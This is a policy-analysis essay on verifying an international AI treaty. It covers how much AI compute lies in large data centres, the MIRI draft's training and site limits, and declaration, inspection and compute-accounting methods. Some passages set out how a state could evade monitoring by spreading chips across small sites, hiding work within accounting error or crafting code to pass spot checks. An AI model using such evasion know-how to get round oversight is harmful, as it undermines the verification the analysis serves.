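The main reason to expect this is that Epoch chose to leave out most sites that opened before 2024. The five hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute, were building very large campuses long before then. Few of the chips in use are that old, but a company can put new chips in an old building. Alibaba did this at Zhangbei, where it fitted new chillers to six buildings over about a year and a half. If a hyperscaler puts 20 megawatts of AI chips into an older cloud campus with 150 megawatts of IT power, those chips are in a large site even though most of the site is used for other work.

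Epoch's cooling model also doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centre design, which has no obvious fans on the outside. One of these data centres can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, so a count based on cooling equipment may currently leave out a good deal of compute. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

Records are also worse outside the United States, where many local governments don't put building permits online. Some of the foreign sites missing from Epoch's list are probably large. Epoch has lowered its minimum size for sites abroad to make the list more balanced. Its information on the listed sites is incomplete. When the list had 96 sites, Epoch could name a chip owner for 86, sometimes only as a guess, and give a street address for 82.

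However, Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find because a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts needs new power lines, takes up a lot of land and gets local news coverage. The sites Epoch has not found after a year of searching are therefore likely to be smaller on average than those it has. Recent additions are consistent with this, since the list grew by 13 sites between mid-September and the end of November but coverage rose by only two percentage points. The rise may also have been small because some of the new sites were still under construction and because the world total was growing.

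Epoch warns that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. The unlisted 54 per cent comes to about 19 million H100e, which would need around 18 gigawatts of IT power. If it were all in small sites, there would be 370 of 50 megawatts each, or more than 900 of 20 megawatts. Inference doesn't have to run in one place, so hundreds of such sites would not be surprising.

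Most AI compute therefore plausibly stands in large sites, and probably does if older cloud campuses count, but nobody has established this. A safer claim is that about two fifths stands in large sites that outsiders have identified. If coverage is near the bottom of Epoch's interval, that share falls to about a quarter, and at least a third of the unlisted compute would have to be in large sites for them to hold a majority. If coverage is near the top, the large sites on the list would hold a majority on their own.

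One research group could find 46 per cent of the world's compute from public sources. Owners know where their chips are, so a treaty might begin with declarations that cover far more. But other parties could not yet use public evidence to check whether those declarations were complete.

Compute appears more concentrated at some of the companies that train frontier models. By Epoch's figures, about 680,000 of the roughly one million H100e that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 were at two Amazon campuses, New Carlisle and Madison County. Four campuses that Epoch links to OpenAI held just under a million H100e, compared with OpenAI's total of about 1.7 million, but OpenAI shared two of them with Microsoft, so its compute could be much less concentrated than these figures suggest. The two Colossus sites held 560,000 of the 600,000 to 700,000 H100e attributed to xAI, but this is weak evidence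 of concentration because Epoch worked out xAI's total from its analysis of the same sites.

### Horinger and the Chinese sites

China is harder to assess from outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published in November 2026, reconstructs a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia almost building by building. Construction began in October 2023 in three zones, only two of which later had enough cooling for AI. Epoch judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because a satellite image showed coloured blurs over some of the fans, a sign that the blades were turning. In May 2026 an image showed blurs over a second building too, and cars parked in front of it. With a third building in August, the study estimates that the campus had 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e.

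The campus would hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. The article also describes how Epoch checked its estimate of 286 megawatts for four buildings, one not yet running, against the campus substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and the backup generators, which can supply 230. Those figures make the power estimate fairly solid. The number of chips is less certain because Epoch infers it from Huawei's sales, and analysts disagree widely about how large those sales are.

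Epoch found that Horinger had 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. After the late-November update to Colossus 2, the figure would be between 5 and 6 per cent. The gap in electricity is smaller because Huawei's chips do less work for the same power. Horinger has about 14 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power, but each megawatt supports about 480 H100 equivalents at Horinger and almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. A 100-megawatt cut-off would therefore cover a Huawei site with fewer than 50,000 H100 equivalents, while an American site with the newest chips could hold well over 100,000 and stay below it.

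Huawei's Horinger campus is a large site by power, but it contains only a small part of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of about 2.7 million H100e for the country, including smuggled chips and capacity rented from Western cloud companies. The newsletter's own calculation, based on how much compute Chinese AI companies need, gave 2.8 million, though its author says much of it is guesswork. Horinger would be about 3 per cent of either total.

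Huawei's campus is also one of many in the area. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that local authorities count 62 data-centre projects at various stages around Horinger, including complexes for China Mobile and two large banks. Official documents put the area's AI computing capacity at 146,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). If officials measured that in 16-bit arithmetic, it equals nearly 150,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), more than half of them at Huawei's campus. If they used 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about 74,000 H100e, less than Epoch finds at Huawei's campus alone, so the 16-bit reading is more likely. The other projects would then share fewer than 70,000 H100e, and many of them must be small, unfinished or meant for ordinary computing.

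Larger Chinese sites are planned. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and Xataka relays a forecast of 151,000 for a sister campus at Wuhu by December 2027. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw about a gigawatt, although the timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The energy company Envision built the first 120 megawatts of a campus at Ulanqab, in the same region, in less than a year and plans up to 800 megawatts by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* says the design omits the usual central chiller plant. That could make the campus harder to measure with a model that relies on spotting standard cooling units.

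If these plans go ahead, more of China's compute will be in large sites. But nobody has published a figure for China alone, so its current share could be well above or below the world's.

### Whether concentration is rising

The world's largest site was Colossus 1 in September 2024, with 100,000 H100e, then New Carlisle in June 2025, with 300,000, and Prometheus in May 2026, with 760,000. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, reports Epoch's finding that global AI computing capacity also doubles every seven months. That rate is close to the threefold growth in chips sold that Epoch estimated for 2025.

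The largest site's share of the world's compute has therefore changed much less than its size. It was about 3.4 per cent at the end of March 2026, and Colossus 2 had roughly 4 per cent in late November. Errors in either estimate could explain the difference. Epoch said in June that it expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If that is right, the largest site's share will fall for most of a year, until Google's planned site at Goodnight, Texas, raises it again, followed by the QTS campus at Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion.

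Record sites are a poor measure of concentration, because the five largest hold only about an eighth of the total. The fixed set of sites in the September data is better evidence, and it shows no clear rise in concentration between March and September. Construction plans don't suggest a rise either. The five largest planned sites, led by Fairwater Wisconsin at 2,263 megawatts, should have about 9.1 gigawatts of IT power when finished. The September list should have about 35 gigawatts by the end of 2028, so the top five would hold 26 per cent of it, against 28 per cent now. This projection includes only sites where construction has begun, and new projects could raise or lower the share.

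Some of the plans will also be delayed. In November 2025 Epoch expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it had moved its estimate to the second quarter of 2028.

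## How small a site can still matter

Outsiders have located large sites that hold about two fifths of the world's AI compute. Whether the rest endangers a treaty depends on what the treaty limits. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s would matter little under a cap on the total stock of chips, since the equivalent of roughly 36 million H100s was running worldwide in December 2026. But if the treaty capped the size of training runs, a run at that site could exceed the limit in a week.

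### From a training limit to a number of chips

The time a cluster needs for a training run is

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}},$$

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The table assumes H100s with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
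|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 40 years |
| 5,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 145 days |

The largest of these runs is about 13 times the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1. Starting it with 5,000 H100s would make little sense, because it would take eight years and newer chips and methods would overtake the model long before it finished. But 5,000 H100s are more than enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and they need only about 7 megawatts of IT power. A cluster at the planned US licensing threshold, about 750 H100s, could do that run in 39 days.

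Negotiators would use the formula in reverse, starting from the largest run they want to allow and the longest secret run they consider plausible, to calculate how many chips could complete a run of that size in that time. At the table's settings, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 80 chips, one of 10²⁶ about 8,000, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ about 40,000. Forty thousand H100s draw around 55 megawatts, and Blackwell chips with the same capacity draw less than 30.

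All of these clusters would fit in sites below the 100-megawatt line. A site just under the line and full of Blackwell chips could perform nearly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so a treaty that monitored only larger sites could enforce a training cap of about that size or higher. A lower cap would require a lower size threshold. If the parties were confident of discovering a secret run within three months, the threshold for a given cap could be higher, because exceeding the cap in that time would take four times as many chips as exceeding it in a year.

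### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival and wants governments to stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains the text of a possible treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the limit on further training would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because many of those models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and anyone can download some of them.

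The draft's site limit is far below any other threshold discussed so far. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about 22 kilowatts. A single rack of 72 Blackwell chips is about 11 times the limit. The draft also treats chips in different places as one group if they run workloads together, or if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.

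Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of the training time. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with five years in the table above. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. Since the draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, the two-year figure is the safer one for judging the ban. On the same assumptions, an undeclared group of 16 could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. The drafters accept this because models trained at that scale have so far looked harmless.

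Many people who support some limit on AI would find these numbers too strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI says a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. A reader of that post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Companies that have only recently accepted those laws would see a limit ten or a hundred times lower as a ban on most of their work.

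MIRI's defence is that nobody can say in advance how much compute a dangerous model would take, and that by the time someone has trained one it may be too late to contain it. Its post describes even 10²⁴ as a gamble that existing methods and data can't produce a superintelligence at that scale. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but not a reason for choosing 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵.

Another reader raised the opposite problem, that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 at full speed could supply that in a little over a day. No inspectorate could enforce a limit that low, so the reader argued that governments should plan so that they never have to. MIRI nearly concedes the point for its own site limit, saying that monitors probably can't reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. The site limit is therefore best understood as a legal line that makes a large secret project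 harder to assemble, but that can be only partly enforced for the smallest clusters it covers.

### Thresholds lose their force over time

MIRI's better reply to the objection that its limit is too strict is that algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed to train a model of given ability, through changes to the model's design, data and training procedure. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. Its post imagined an agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. At that rate, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which looked well below the frontier in 2025, would by then allow models about as good as those that took 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI wrote, a range that includes both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

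A size threshold decays in the same way. If a site of *n*₀ chips is the smallest that can train a model of some given ability today, the smallest after *t* years will have

$$n(t) = \frac{n_0}{3^t}$$

chips. Starting from 100,000 H100s, that gives about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 1,200 after four. Starting from 16, it gives less than one H100 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues draw the conclusion that, if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

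A treaty threshold set in megawatts would become outdated even faster, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times a year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this cuts the power needed for a given ability nearly fivefold each year. Work that required a 100-megawatt site would need 21 megawatts after one year and little more than 4 after two.

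The rate is uncertain. According to MIRI's post, more recent data appear to show a much faster trend than threefold a year, but the post gives no figure. If the true rate were tenfold a year, work that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 1,000 in two years, instead of 11,000. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself. If parties revised their thresholds on a fixed schedule, one such discovery could make the thresholds outdated before the next revision.

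The protection a size threshold gives could well decay more slowly under a treaty. Researchers have made their gains with fast-growing amounts of compute for experiments, and an agreement that restricted large runs would also restrict some of the tests that show which ideas work at scale. MIRI does not count on this slowdown being enough and would also ban the relevant research. Without such a ban, the parties would have to lower the threshold every year or accept that sites beneath it could produce increasingly capable models. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 5,000 H100s would have to fall below 600 within two years to give the same protection.

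### Training one model at several sites

The formula counts chips regardless of their location, but ordinary training requires them to be close together. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that developers divide a large model among many chips that work in step. They usually run several copies of the model at once, each on different data. After every step, the copies exchange their gradients, the corrections calculated for each parameter, and all apply the same update. Without this exchange, the copies would diverge. Every chip has to wait for the slowest part of the exchange to finish.

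Scher and Thiergart estimate that one training step for Llama 3.1 takes about six seconds and that a full set of gradients comes to some 810 gigabytes. Links inside a cluster can each run at more than 400 gigabits per second, and many of them work in parallel. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey of methods for large models, reports that decentralised projects have less than 10 gigabits per second between sites. At 10 gigabits per second, sending the gradients after each step would take almost 11 minutes, so the chips would be idle 99 per cent of the time.

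Distributed training reduces the waiting by synchronising less often. Each site trains its own copy for, say, 100 steps before the sites combine their changes. The chips then compute for about ten minutes between exchanges and sit idle roughly half the time. Compressing the exchanged data a hundredfold would shorten each exchange to six or seven seconds and cut the idle time to about 1 per cent. Training separately also causes a loss that is harder to calculate, because the copies diverge and their average may have learned less than a single model would have from the same number of FLOP.

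Experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggest that this loss can be small, at least for small models. In one that Scher and Thiergart describe, a model with 150 million parameters synchronised only every 500 steps and did about as well as with ordinary training. Another group found that a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse when it synchronised every 125 steps, and worse still at every 500. A third group trained a model with 7 billion parameters but did not adjust for total compute, so its result does not show how large the loss was. The evidence for compression comes from fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on a finished model, where compression reduced traffic 117-fold without harming results. Scher and Thiergart think the two techniques together could probably reduce traffic 10,000-fold, though they warn that multiplying the two results is imprecise.

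Later public runs have been larger but remain far from the frontier. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a 2025 run that trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters, in which each participant held only some of the model's layers and passed intermediate results to others. If its developers had used as much data per parameter as Meta did for Llama 3.1, the run would have taken about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, just above MIRI's threshold for monitoring and about 1/3,000 of the compute used for Llama 3.1. The mixture-of-experts survey reports a method for models of up to 100 billion parameters that compresses the data exchanged and continues local training during the exchange. None of these results measures the efficiency loss in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

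However, small experiments may overstate the difficulty. *Unextractable Protocol Models* cites work showing that when participants divide a model by layers, computation grows faster than communication as the model gets bigger. The paper also suggests the field is further along than many researchers realise. An earlier group of volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken over three months on a standard server with eight older Nvidia chips.

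The best evidence at frontier scale comes from Google, which trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Its own network was fast enough for the sites to synchronise at every training step, as is standard. Outsiders estimate that the run used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 TPUs each. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google has not made clear how many sites took part or how far apart they were. The run shows that a company with good enough links can treat separate buildings as one cluster, but a secret project might not have such links.

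Commercial developers have little reason to split training runs across small sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, averaging over 800 megawatts each. Epoch expects developers to build single campuses of several gigawatts before they adopt decentralized training. If frontier companies do spread their runs this way, monitoring large sites under a treaty will still cover every site involved.

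A government that wanted to break a treaty could spread its chips across small sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, it splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site draws about 6 megawatts, and a regime that looked only for clusters of 100,000 chips would find none. They assume, for illustration, that the split costs 30 per cent more than a single site, and judge that a state could easily afford it. If the split instead added 30 per cent to the training time, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would last 188 days instead of 145. Even if the time doubled, the run would take less than ten months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise assumes that monitoring has to cover small sites.

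*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation uses several clusters that it owns or rents. In decentralised training, a community of contributors supplies the hardware. Both make a project harder to detect and to shut down, but they involve very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that community training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale. At that rate, runs of 10²² FLOP would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 months. But Epoch thinks such projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, because they would have to attract so many chips. A state that already owned the chips would not need to attract contributors.

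The number of chips therefore remains the main constraint. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* makes the same point about a legitimate use of distributed training, which would give Europe no new chips but could combine clusters that are each too small for frontier work. RAND estimates Europe's operating capacity at about 123,000 H100e at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. The American figure is far below what chip sales and customs records imply, so RAND's count probably leaves out much of the hardware. Even the 123,000 H100e it counts in Europe, if pooled without loss, could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

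A lower size threshold forces a secret project to use more sites. A project with 100,000 H100s would need 20 sites under a threshold just above 5,000 chips, 100 sites under one just above 1,000, and more than 6,000 sites under MIRI's limit. Each extra site needs power, staff and a network connection, and the efficiency loss probably grows with the number of copies. A low threshold can therefore deter very large runs even if monitors miss many of the small sites. It does less to enforce a low training cap. Eighty H100s can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, and 80 is only five times MIRI's site limit, so MIRI's draft depends heavily on its additional rule against linking undeclared groups.

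### Inference, reinforcement learning and automated research

Everything so far concerns the first stage of training, which needs fast links most. Inference needs them much less, since each site can run its own copy of the model and send out only answers. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that a group of chips working on Llama 3.1 has to exchange about 131 gigabytes per second during training, but only about 85 kilobytes per second while generating text, which is about 1.5 million times less.

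For inference, the smallest site that matters is one that can hold the model in memory. Llama 3.1's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is within the MIRI draft's memory limit for an undeclared group. At 20 per cent utilisation, Scher and Thiergart's example figure for inference, 16 H100s could generate up to about 4,000 tokens per second. If each AI agent produces 50 tokens per second, 16 H100s could run about 80 agents and 5,000 could run about 25,000. The real numbers could differ severalfold, because agents also spend time reading long documents and many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token.

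A treaty that limited the use of finished models would therefore have to reach much smaller sites than one that limited training. Scher and colleagues, whose draft concentrates on preventing dangerous models, acknowledge that controlling inference once such a model existed would need more invasive measures. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could keep the number of sites manageable by holding a model's parameters in a few very secure data centres, which monitors could then watch instead of every cluster able to run the model. But this can't work for a model whose developer has already released it, and a small model may run on a laptop.

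Reinforcement learning falls between the two, since only the chips that adjust the parameters need fast links. The chips that generate attempts only have to receive an updated copy of the model from time to time and send back text and scores. If generating attempts takes 80 per cent of the chip time in a project with 100,000 H100s, only 20,000 would need to be in one place, drawing about 28 megawatts. The other 80,000 could be in many small sites with modest connections. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and the share varies with the task, but a size threshold for this kind of training should be several times lower than one for the first stage.

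MIRI's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models partly addresses this. Sixteen H100s would need about six months to reach it at 40 per cent utilisation, or ten weeks on MIRI's more optimistic assumptions. The draft defines a training run broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but synthetic data is a harder case. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers may come to spend most of their compute on generating good training examples and only a small part on adjusting the parameters. The total would be as large as before, but most of it would be inference on scattered chips, which a FLOP limit would miss unless the rules counted that inference too.

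A limit on single runs works least well for automated AI research. MIRI cites OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would use compute for inference and for experiments to test its ideas, many of them small. A site with 5,000 H100s could run more than 6,000 experiments of 10²² FLOP in a year without any crossing MIRI's threshold for monitoring. If the experiments led to better algorithms, every training limit in the treaty would become less effective sooner. A limit on site size works better here than a limit on run size, because it brings the hardware under observation however the operator divides up the work.

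An allocation rule such as Dean and Larsen's, which would cut research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, would also cover this activity. The significance of hidden sites would then depend on how much compute they add to the research allowance. For a company with 1.7 million H100e, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the 20 per cent allowance is 340,000. Twenty hidden sites with 5,000 H100s each would increase its research capacity by almost 30 per cent. One such site would add 1.5 per cent, which the other parties might be willing to overlook.

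### What a larger total still buys

Scattered and hidden compute is at a disadvantage in all these activities. Better algorithms help everyone who has them, but those with the most chips gain more ability from them. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. They conclude that monitoring those who control large amounts of compute may be enough if a policy targets only the most capable models of the day.

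The rate of algorithmic progress roughly determines the size of the advantage. Suppose that declared companies train with 100,000 H100s while a hidden project has 5,000, a twentieth as many. If both have access to the same methods and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the hidden project will match today's declared models in about 2.7 years. If it falls tenfold a year, the delay will be only 1.3 years. In either case, the project will stay behind for as long as the companies keep and use their advantage in compute.

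A treaty that slows the frontier can rely on this protection but also weakens it. If the declared companies cut back as much as in Dean and Larsen's example, their advantage over a hidden project would shrink by a factor of 3.3, or a little over a year at the threefold rate. The parties could allow for that by choosing a threshold low enough to keep any likely hidden project several years behind.

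Under a treaty that holds the frontier at a fixed level, the performance effect gives no protection. If every declared company obeyed a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden site with 5,000 H100s would overtake the best new legal model after six days of training. In a year it could complete a run more than 60 times the limit.

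## How sites would be declared and the declarations checked

Once the parties to a treaty agree on a size threshold, each has to list its sites above it and give the others good reason to believe the list. Nuclear treaties offer a working model, though an AI treaty would track chips instead of uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nearly all states must report the amount and location of the nuclear material on their territory, including fuel for power stations. International inspectors then compare those reports with each plant's accounts, layout and surveillance records.

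### What a declaration contains

A declaration needs to give the other parties enough detail to find the site, work out its capacity and check each declared item against evidence that the declaring state doesn't control.

| Item | Why the other parties need it | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location and boundary | To know which buildings to visit | Satellite images, building permits |
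| Owner, operator and tenants | To know who holds the records | Contracts, company accounts |
| Chip types, numbers and serial numbers | To calculate capacity and do chip accounting | Count on site, chip makers' sales records |
| IT power and cooling | To set a ceiling on the number of chips | Substation, cooling units, meters |
| Network links | To see which chips can work as one cluster | Inspection of cables and switches |

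Inspectors can also check the declared items against one another. Suppose a state declares 60,000 H100s at a site with 100 megawatts of IT power. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips need 84 megawatts, and the other 16 could run about 11,000 more. The owner may have left room to expand, but inspectors would know to ask about the spare power.

Shared buildings, such as the one in Atlanta that houses some of SpaceXAI's chips, make it harder to draw a site's boundary. In its draft, MIRI asks states to keep AI chips apart from other computers, because mixing them makes the chips' use harder to verify. But on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two of its researchers, MIRI accepts that separating them may cause more trouble than monitoring mixed sites.

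Outsiders can check a site's location, and roughly its power, without the owner's help. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, found two sites where images and announcements differed, and it recommends satellite images as one check among several. Counting chips from outside is much harder. On 6 November, for example, Epoch AI lowered its estimated count of Huawei's main chip at Horinger by 11 per cent (*AI data centers updates*). A team inside the building could count the chips directly.

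### Reporting rules so far

The United States began to set up a declaration system under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to make companies report their large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. It applied to clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had internal links above 100 gigabits per second. That much computing power, in 16-bit arithmetic, takes about 100,000 H100s, or 140 megawatts of IT power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final.

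The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, also wrote terms for large companies that had advance approval to install chips in many countries. These companies had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building a data centre in a country they had not named. The terms were part of the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which Trump also rescinded, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes.

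The planned licensing rule that the press reported in November 2026 would have a far lower threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, close to TechCrunch's figure of 750. The rule's terms could change before it takes effect. It would cover only capacity offered to customers from restricted countries, so it would not produce a full list of foreign data centres.

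These rules were all written to inform the US government, which has no obligation to share the information with Beijing. They could still make a treaty easier to start, because companies that already report their clusters at home have the records an international declaration would need.

### The first inspection

Inspectors on a first visit would walk through every hall, compare the floor plan and power supply with the declaration, and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart think states could start such visits immediately, since the visits require only permission to enter and no new technology.

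A full count is unnecessary at a large site. If a fraction *f* of the racks do not match the declaration and inspectors open *m* racks at random, the chance that they find at least one false rack is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^m.$$

If 1 per cent of racks are falsely declared, inspectors who open 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false rack. A site with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 racks if each holds 72, so they would open roughly a fifth of the racks. The sample shows whether the declared racks contain the declared chips. It can't reveal chips in a room the inspectors were never shown, so they also need the floor plan and the power readings.

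They would also want to know that the chips are genuine. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, given at an event of the research organisation FAR.AI, described platform attestation, an existing feature that provides cryptographic proof that a chip is, for example, a real Nvidia product with current security updates. The proof depends on a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. A Chinese inspector would therefore have to trust an American company such as Nvidia, and an American inspector at Horinger would have to trust Huawei. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete monitoring system, avoids depending on that trust by never relying on keys or tamper-evident seals alone.

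### Keeping the chips in place

The count is accurate only for the day it is made. To keep it up to date, inspectors can install cameras at the doors, seal the racks and return at short notice. Maintenance makes this laborious. If 5 per cent of a site's 100,000 chips fail in a year, technicians replace nearly a hundred a week, and a dishonest operator could send out working chips as broken ones. Inspectors would have to record the serial number of every chip that leaves and either track it to a repair shop or see it destroyed.

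Location checks over the network could reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *The AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's July 2025 plan proposed location verification to help enforce export controls. Knowing the rough area may be enough for that purpose, but a treaty inspector would need to know which building the chip is in, and whether someone had extracted its key and put it in another device.

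MIRI doubts that present chips are secure enough for remote checks, so it wants all of them kept in declared buildings. It relies on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state that feared being caught, though weaker versions could be ready in months. MIRI knows of no significant progress since then. But it thinks adding such mechanisms to existing chips could take only one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.

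### Accounting for what the chips do

Cameras can show that the chips are still in the building, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Compute accounting tries to rule out hidden work by comparing the chip time available with the time that the declared workloads explain:

$$\text{unexplained time} = \text{chips} \times \text{hours} - \text{chip time of declared work}.$$

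A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for these only to within 5 per cent, 3.6 million could be missing, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running all month. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit in MIRI's draft. At a site with 2,000 chips, the same percentage error would hide only 100 chips, which would need about ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Very large sites therefore need much more accurate accounting than small ones if the treaty has a low training limit.

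The hardest quantity to check is the operator's efficiency. A company that learned to do its declared work 5 per cent faster could use the time saved for undeclared work without reporting the improvement. Power meters help because busy chips draw more power than idle ones, but inspectors must still estimate how long the declared work should take on that hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this estimate among the open research problems.

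Inspectors also have to check that the site is doing the work the operator declared. In the working draft, devices called network taps copy the data passing between chips. The operator hands over a hash of its records in advance, which is a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Inspectors later choose some of the records at random, repeat the work on a separate computer with no outside connection, and compare the results. The arithmetic is the same as for the racks. If 1 per cent of the records are false, repeating the work for 300 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the site produced.

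Those odds assume that an honest record always passes and a false one always fails, and neither is certain yet. AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation because they may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. An operator could also design code and data to look right when only part of the calculation is repeated, which Baker and colleagues treat as another unsolved problem.

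Restrictions on the hardware could make the task easier. *Article VII* on If Anyone Builds It would let inspectors limit the bandwidth between chips so that the chips can serve customers but can't easily train models. A limit of 10 megabytes per second would give a group of chips over a hundred times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart estimate for generating text with Llama 3.1, but sending a full set of gradients would take more than 22 hours. The limit would slow training much less if the operator used distributed-training methods. If the chips exchanged data only after every ten minutes or so of computation, and compressed it a hundredfold, training would take about two and a third times as long, plus whatever time the operator lost to less efficient training. The limit would also be of little use at a site where the treaty allowed some training.

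Declaration, chip counting, cameras and power metering all work today, but no one can yet prove that every chip-hour went to a permitted use. Under MIRI's proposal, where inspectors can't get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

### When the figures disagree

Suppose inspectors expect 100,000 H100s and find 99,200. The missing 800 may be in repair, in transit or on the wrong list. But 800 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 days, so if the treaty's training limit is that low, the parties can't ignore a discrepancy of under 1 per cent.

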